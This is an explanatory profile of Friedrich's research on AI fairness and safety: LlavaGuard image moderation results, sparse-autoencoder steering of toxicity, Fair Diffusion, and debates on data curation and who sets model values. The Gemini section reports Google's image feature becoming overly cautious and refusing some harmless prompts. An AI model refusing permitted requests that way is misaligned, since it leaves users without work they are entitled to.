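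The table compares LlavaGuard with other models on these test examples. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe images, so guessing gives 50%. The last column is the percentage of images correctly rated safe after a policy change, calculated here from the published accuracy and a combined score.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe images caught | Policy changes followed |
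|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion parameters | 90.8% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| LlavaGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 88.7% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 56.0% | 82.2% |
| ImageGuard | 71.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 66.9% | 45.2% | 54.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 50.3% | 0.6% | 100% |

Llama Guard 3 Vision has a perfect result in the last column because it rates almost every image safe. ImageGuard catches most unsafe images but still rejects them when the policy allows them. Only the two LlavaGuard models do well in all three columns.

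LlavaGuard had an advantage, though, because its training and test images came from the same collection and were labeled by the same team. The other models had learned other definitions of "unsafe", and Meta designed Llama Guard 3 Vision for conversations about images, not for image moderation. The comparison used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer general models may do much better. The team also showed people LlavaGuard's assessments of images from other collections. These people agreed with 88% of the ratings and 81% of the explanations, but seeing the assessments first may have made them more inclined to agree.

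Helff and colleagues also ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs that researchers have long used to train image classifiers. It rated about 20,000 of them, or 1.5%, as unsafe. Because so few images are unsafe, wrongly flagging just one safe photograph in 200 would mean that about a third of the 20,000 were mistakes. LlavaGuard is therefore better suited to finding candidates for human review than to deleting images automatically. The team also generated 11,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using prompts known to produce problematic pictures, and LlavaGuard rated 20% of them as unsafe.

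The policy changes in training allowed or forbade whole categories, so these results are weaker evidence about subtler edits, such as permitting hunting rifles but not handguns. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that the flexibility could also let a censor write a policy that suppresses images of a minority or a political movement.

### Tying one internal feature to one concept

LlavaGuard checks output after a generator has produced it. At Lab1141, Friedrich and his colleagues tried to detect and change unwanted content inside a language model before it generates the next word.

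At each step, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that converts this list into a much longer list of features, almost all of which are zero, and then back. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, describe a feature as monosemantic if it corresponds to a single coherent concept.

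Ordinary training leaves it to chance which concepts get their own feature. Toxicity might be spread over dozens of them. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, therefore reserve one feature for a chosen concept and train it with labelled examples. In simplified form, the training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\text{CE}\big(\sigma(f_1),y\big)$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations and $\hat h$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, which the first term keeps accurate. $f_1$ is the reserved feature, $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, and $y$ is 1 for toxic text and 0 for other text. The second term, the cross-entropy, is small when the feature is high for toxic text and low for other text.

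After training, a high value for the feature indicates that the model is about to write something toxic. To prevent this, the program lowers the value and translates the features back into activations, and the model continues from there. The language model's parameters stay the same, as in Fair Diffusion. *SCAR* reports that this can steer text toward or away from a concept without lowering the model's scores on standard benchmarks. The team published a version for Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which has since been replaced.

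The follow-up paper, by Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, was a spotlight at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and Ruben Härle and Friedrich contributed equally. It introduces guided sparse autoencoders, which also use labelled concepts, and a score for how well a single feature captures a concept. To compute the score, the team trains a simple classifier to recognise the concept from the best single feature, which gives an accuracy $a_0$. They then remove that feature to see how much accuracy is lost, and add further features one by one to see how much is gained. The code on Härle and colleagues' project page combines the results as

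$$\text{FMS}=a_0\cdot\frac{m_\text{local}+m_\text{global}}{2},\qquad m_\text{global}=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-a_0)$$

$m_\text{local}$ is high if accuracy collapses without the feature, which means no other feature can replace it. $m_\text{global}$ is high if adding more features barely raises the accuracies $a_i$ above $a_0$. Suppose the best feature alone recognises toxic text with 90% accuracy, adding more features raises this to 94% on average, and $m_\text{local}$ is 0.7. Then $m_\text{global}$ is 0.96 and the score is about 0.75.

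The score can be above zero even when no feature contains any information about the concept. If half the examples are toxic, for instance, then $a_0$ is 0.5, $m_\text{local}$ is 0 and $m_\text{global}$ is 1, which gives a score of 0.25. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the accuracy.

Härle and colleagues tested the guided autoencoders on toxicity, writing style and private attributes. They report that the guided autoencoders had more monosemantic features than ordinary ones and allowed finer steering with less damage to the text. The first result partly follows from the training, which used labels for the same concepts that the score measures, so the steering result is stronger evidence that the method is useful.

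Research from 2026 gives some support to using labels. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* examined ordinary autoencoders in models that process both images and text. Most of their features were hard to interpret, hard to steer with, or both, and the concepts users wanted were often missing. Labels can supply a missing concept, but someone has to collect them for each concept. Filus and Pokuciński criticise the score for depending on labels and propose an alternative that doesn't need them. It checks whether the inputs that activate a feature also activate similar sets of other features.

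*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, from ICML 2026, raises the more basic objection that researchers use "monosemanticity" for several different properties. For example, a feature may reliably detect a concept without playing a single causal role in the model's computation. The score of Härle and colleagues measures detection, so even a high-scoring feature has to be tested by steering to see whether changing it changes the model's behaviour as intended.

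## What Friedrich has said about fairness, safety and control

Outside his research papers, Friedrich has explained his views mainly in hessian.AI's profile *Pragmatic AI for less bias and more fairness*, in the slides for his lecture *Generative AI — explainable and fair?* and in the mission statement on his lab page. All three are undated. The profile is probably from 2023, since it treats his *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper of that year as recent. The newest works he cites in the slides are also from 2023, so he probably gave the lecture late that year or soon after. The Fair Diffusion paper discusses the same questions at greater length, but he wrote it with six co-authors, so it shows what the group could agree on. They submitted it in August 2023, and the journal accepted it in July 2024.

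In the mission statement, Friedrich writes that he wants to make AI systems "socially acceptable". He hopes to do this partly by keeping humans in the loop and partly by learning to debias models "in arbitrary directions", which leaves open who should choose the direction.

### Bias and damage

Friedrich told hessian.AI that it is "virtually impossible" to train a model that has no biases, and that developers should instead ask where a bias causes damage and how to prevent it. One difficulty is that values change. He says a model twenty years ago would probably have approved of a flight to New York, while a model today would probably be more critical. Another difficulty is that corrections introduce their own biases. In his lecture, Friedrich showed celebrity portraits that his group had edited to balance a dataset by gender, and asked, "So, women have lipstick and eyeliner?" The edits could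 balance the number of men and women in the dataset while adding a stereotype about makeup.

The impossibility claim is hard to dispute, because standards of fairness conflict. An image generator that shows men as chief executives as often as they hold the job in reality will fail a 50/50 test. The question about damage is more useful, but his image experiments don't answer it, because a gap of 20 points from equal shares counts the same for every occupation, whether or not it hurts anyone.

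He also argues that people accept some risk from human drivers and shouldn't expect machines to be free of error, though reducing the risk remains "the top priority". One weakness of this comparison is that drivers make different mistakes at different times, while a popular image generator can repeat the same mistake in millions of pictures, always at the expense of the same group.

### Training on everything and steering afterwards

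According to the profile, Friedrich thinks that models should train on data that reflects the whole world. He says a child who isn't supposed to swear "still needs to know and understand" swear words in order to avoid them. In his slides, he asks whether developers should train models only on the world's beauty, or can train them on both beauty and ugliness and still get "(nearly) only beauty". He took these terms from the AI researcher Abeba Birhane and her co-authors, who called the second possibility a fantasy in 2021.

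The swear-word comparison fits guidance well in one respect, because a program needs the model's own estimate of what nudity looks like to steer a picture away from it. The 2023 paper on inappropriate images relies on this. But a child who knows swear words can decide not to use them, while an image generator needs someone to add the steering every time, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

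This is a strong reason to curate the data instead, because removing material before training makes it much harder for a user to get it back. There is no serious case for keeping images of child sexual abuse in the data. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, write that developers should not train on datasets known to contain abusive content. They also warn that including people without their consent can harm them, and that some Indigenous groups have resisted AI projects. Friedrich co-authored the chapter, but its credits don't list him for either passage.

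Another advantage of curated data is that it changes what every user gets by default, so nobody has to remember to switch anything on. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues at the AI video company Runway proposed fine-tuning generators on synthetic pictures of people with varied skin tones and genders in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023).

Friedrich and colleagues give two arguments against relying on data curation. The first is that when Nichol and co-authors filtered a diffusion model's training data in an earlier project, the model remained biased and became worse at handling unfamiliar requests. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that a completely bias-free dataset is not feasible, but one filter is limited evidence for that, and a dataset can be much better without being perfect. Their second argument, which is stronger, is that each definition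 of fairness would need its own dataset and model, whereas with steering a user only has to change a setting.

Web data also probably doesn't reflect "the whole" of anything. Friedrich and colleagues noticed many stock photographs in LAION-5B and say that the dataset represents neither reality nor the entire internet. Collecting more web data doesn't necessarily help. Birhane and co-authors compared LAION-5B with a version less than a tenth of its size and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger one.

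Friedrich sees a role for data curation. His slides list four options: data filtering, changes to training, input and output filters, and moderation at inference time. Near the end he writes that "high-quality data is key". The Fair Diffusion paper likewise says that debiasing every component may be necessary, and presents steering as something people can use until that happens.

*The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (Mundt, Ovalle and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Friedrich co-wrote, is much more sceptical about late corrections. It compares training a model to baking a cake, where nobody can take an egg out afterwards and most changes are only decoration. It recommends choosing and documenting data carefully instead of scraping it at random. Friedrich is the third of eight authors, so the paper may not express his view in every detail.

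The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The cake paper's evidence is about further training of language models, which seems to change their style more than their abilities. Fair Diffusion only changes how often a model does something it can already do. Correcting a weakness in its abilities, such as Stable Diffusion's poor handling of the word "non-binary", would take different training.

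### Who sets a model's values

In the hessian.AI profile, Friedrich asks, "Who actually decides what the world that an AI model reflects should look like?" Without quoting him, the profile adds that it is a major challenge when a few large companies own the models and determine their values. In his slides, Friedrich asks who the new Aldous Huxley (the author of *Brave New World*) is, and names OpenAI, Google and Aleph Alpha as companies that design such worlds.

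In 2023, Friedrich and his co-authors published the Revision Transformer, a method that gives a language model a "revision corpus", a collection of statements that the user writes and can edit. A program converts each question and the stored statements into numerical form and looks for statements similar enough to the question. It adds the best matches before the question in the text the model receives. The model itself does not change, and the user can check which statements influenced the answer.

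Whoever chooses what goes into the corpus gains a great deal of influence. Friedrich imagines filling it with Immanuel Kant's works and asking the simulated philosopher about racism. The sample answer on his slide starts to justify racism. He also asks whether the method could preserve the voices of Holocaust survivors after their deaths, but he doesn't answer the question.

For images, Friedrich and colleagues write that Fair Diffusion lets users regain "some control" from the few organisations that can afford to train large models. That control is limited because the owner of a closed model can still withhold access to the denoising steps.

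Most people leave software settings as they find them, even when they can change them. Suppose a generator shows women in 10% of its firefighter pictures by default, and users who have asked for equal shares of men and women create 5% of all such pictures. Women then appear in only 12% of the total, because the other 95% of pictures still follow the company's default.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that someone could fill in the lookup table beforehand, so that the correction runs automatically. This would solve the problem of users leaving the defaults unchanged, but it would return control to the provider if the provider fills in the table. User control also gives no say to the groups shown in the pictures, because a user who prefers a stereotype can keep it.

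Friedrich has since worked with Aleph Alpha and joined Meta, one of the large companies that build such models. Neither step shows that he changed his mind. The lab page that announces his Meta post still carries the old mission statement, but people often leave such texts unedited.

### No single correct proportion

In the Fair Diffusion experiments, Friedrich and colleagues aim for equal shares, but they say they don't argue for any particular proportion or political direction. They also see uses for matching workforce statistics and for deliberate over-representation. For example, an advertisement for firefighters could temporarily show a higher share of women than the job has, to draw attention to discrimination or encourage girls who are interested in the work. A publisher could also reduce an existing over-representation gradually, so that the public gets used to the new proportions.

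Whether a picture misleads depends on its purpose. A recruitment poster shows whom the fire service hopes to attract, so nobody is misled if half the people on it are women. A reader who sees the same picture in a textbook may take it as a description of the workforce. The paper cites earlier research for the effect on young people but doesn't test that effect. The proposal also isn't politically neutral, because gradually changing what the public regards as normal is a political aim, even if many people would welcome the result.

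The group admits that malicious users could use the method to increase bias and reduce diversity, and calls for ways to detect this. Detection would be difficult, since a setting of 70% men could come from a sexist or from someone copying official statistics. The method adds little danger in the hands of a single user, since anyone can already type "male firefighter", but a provider that quietly put a skewed proportion in the lookup table could do far more damage.

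### Gemini as a test of automatic diversity

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini app the ability to generate pictures of people. It suspended the feature about three weeks later, on 22 February, after what Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described as a viral week of historically inaccurate images. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that the app had produced a racially diverse group when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers and had added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers.

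The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become far too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

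In discussing how training data is mixed, Mundt and colleagues treat the case as an attempt at diversity that went too far and worked against its own aim. Raghavan blames the tuning of a feature built on Google's Imagen 2 model, but doesn't explain whether this meant further training or hidden changes to the user's prompt. The case is therefore weak evidence about data mixing but good evidence that a blanket instruction can go badly wrong, though Raghavan doesn't report how often it did.

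Fair Diffusion, as its developers tested it, changes proportions at the request of the user, who knows what the new proportions are and can switch them off. Google made that choice for all Gemini users, and Raghavan mentions no setting that would have let them change it.

The mechanism could still make the same mistake, as with the medieval blacksmith. An entry for "soldier" in a user's lookup table would push about half of all Wehrmacht soldiers towards looking female. The user could at least find the entry and delete it. If a company filled in the table instead, as Friedrich and colleagues suggest, its customers would be in much the same position as Gemini's. A table limited to occupations with a known bias would produce fewer absurd images than a rule for all pictures of people, but it would still need exceptions for historical scenes and for users who name a specific group.

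### Participation

In two papers, Friedrich and his co-authors favour letting the people a system affects help to shape it, rather than leaving decisions to individual users' settings.

Mundt and colleagues want participation to range from consultation to shared ownership, and they warn that adding diverse people to an unchanged process achieves little. Part of their reason is mathematical. Developers usually train and judge a model by its average loss, or error, over $N$ examples:

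$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal L_n(\theta)$$

Overall accuracy gives every example the same weight, so a small group barely affects it. If a model is right 95% of the time for most people but 50% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of the data, its overall accuracy is 94.55%, and the failure is almost invisible. The paper recommends looking at individual cases and comparing several measures, and acknowledges that participation is hard to put into practice.

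The social impact chapter grew out of workshops with experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. Its credits name Friedrich for the sections on bias and cultural values. In the cultural values section, Solaiman and colleagues write that generative AI cannot be neutral because there is no "view from nowhere", and that what one culture finds appropriate may be unsafe in another. Kersting similarly told TUM (2025) that image generators "illustrate our prejudices in high resolution". The credits don't name Friedrich for the sections on the concentration of power or on imposing one culture's norms on others, although these come close to his own question about who decides.

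The chapter ends with a call for developers to consult "all relevant stakeholders" throughout. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) similarly want people with different perspectives to join the debate over what an evaluation should measure. Consultation can reveal harms that developers would miss, but somebody still has to decide who counts as relevant and what to do when participants disagree. Friedrich's individual settings avoid such disputes by letting each user choose, but this excludes everyone else the choice affects from the decision.

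### Regulation and catastrophic risk

The only known comment Friedrich has made on his own about regulation is in his slides, where he calls the choice of values for language models "currently quite unregulated". He doesn't say which rules he would like. The remark probably predates the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

Friedrich does not appear to have made any public statement about catastrophic risk from AI. On his personal site, he lists AI safety and alignment among his research topics and says that preventing "harmful or biased outputs" becomes critical as systems grow more powerful and more widely used. Mundt, Friedrich and six colleagues complain that terms such as "frontier AI" draw attention away from what systems can do now and towards "long-term speculation". Their criticism is about how companies sell AI, and doesn't show how likely Friedrich thinks a catastrophe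 is.
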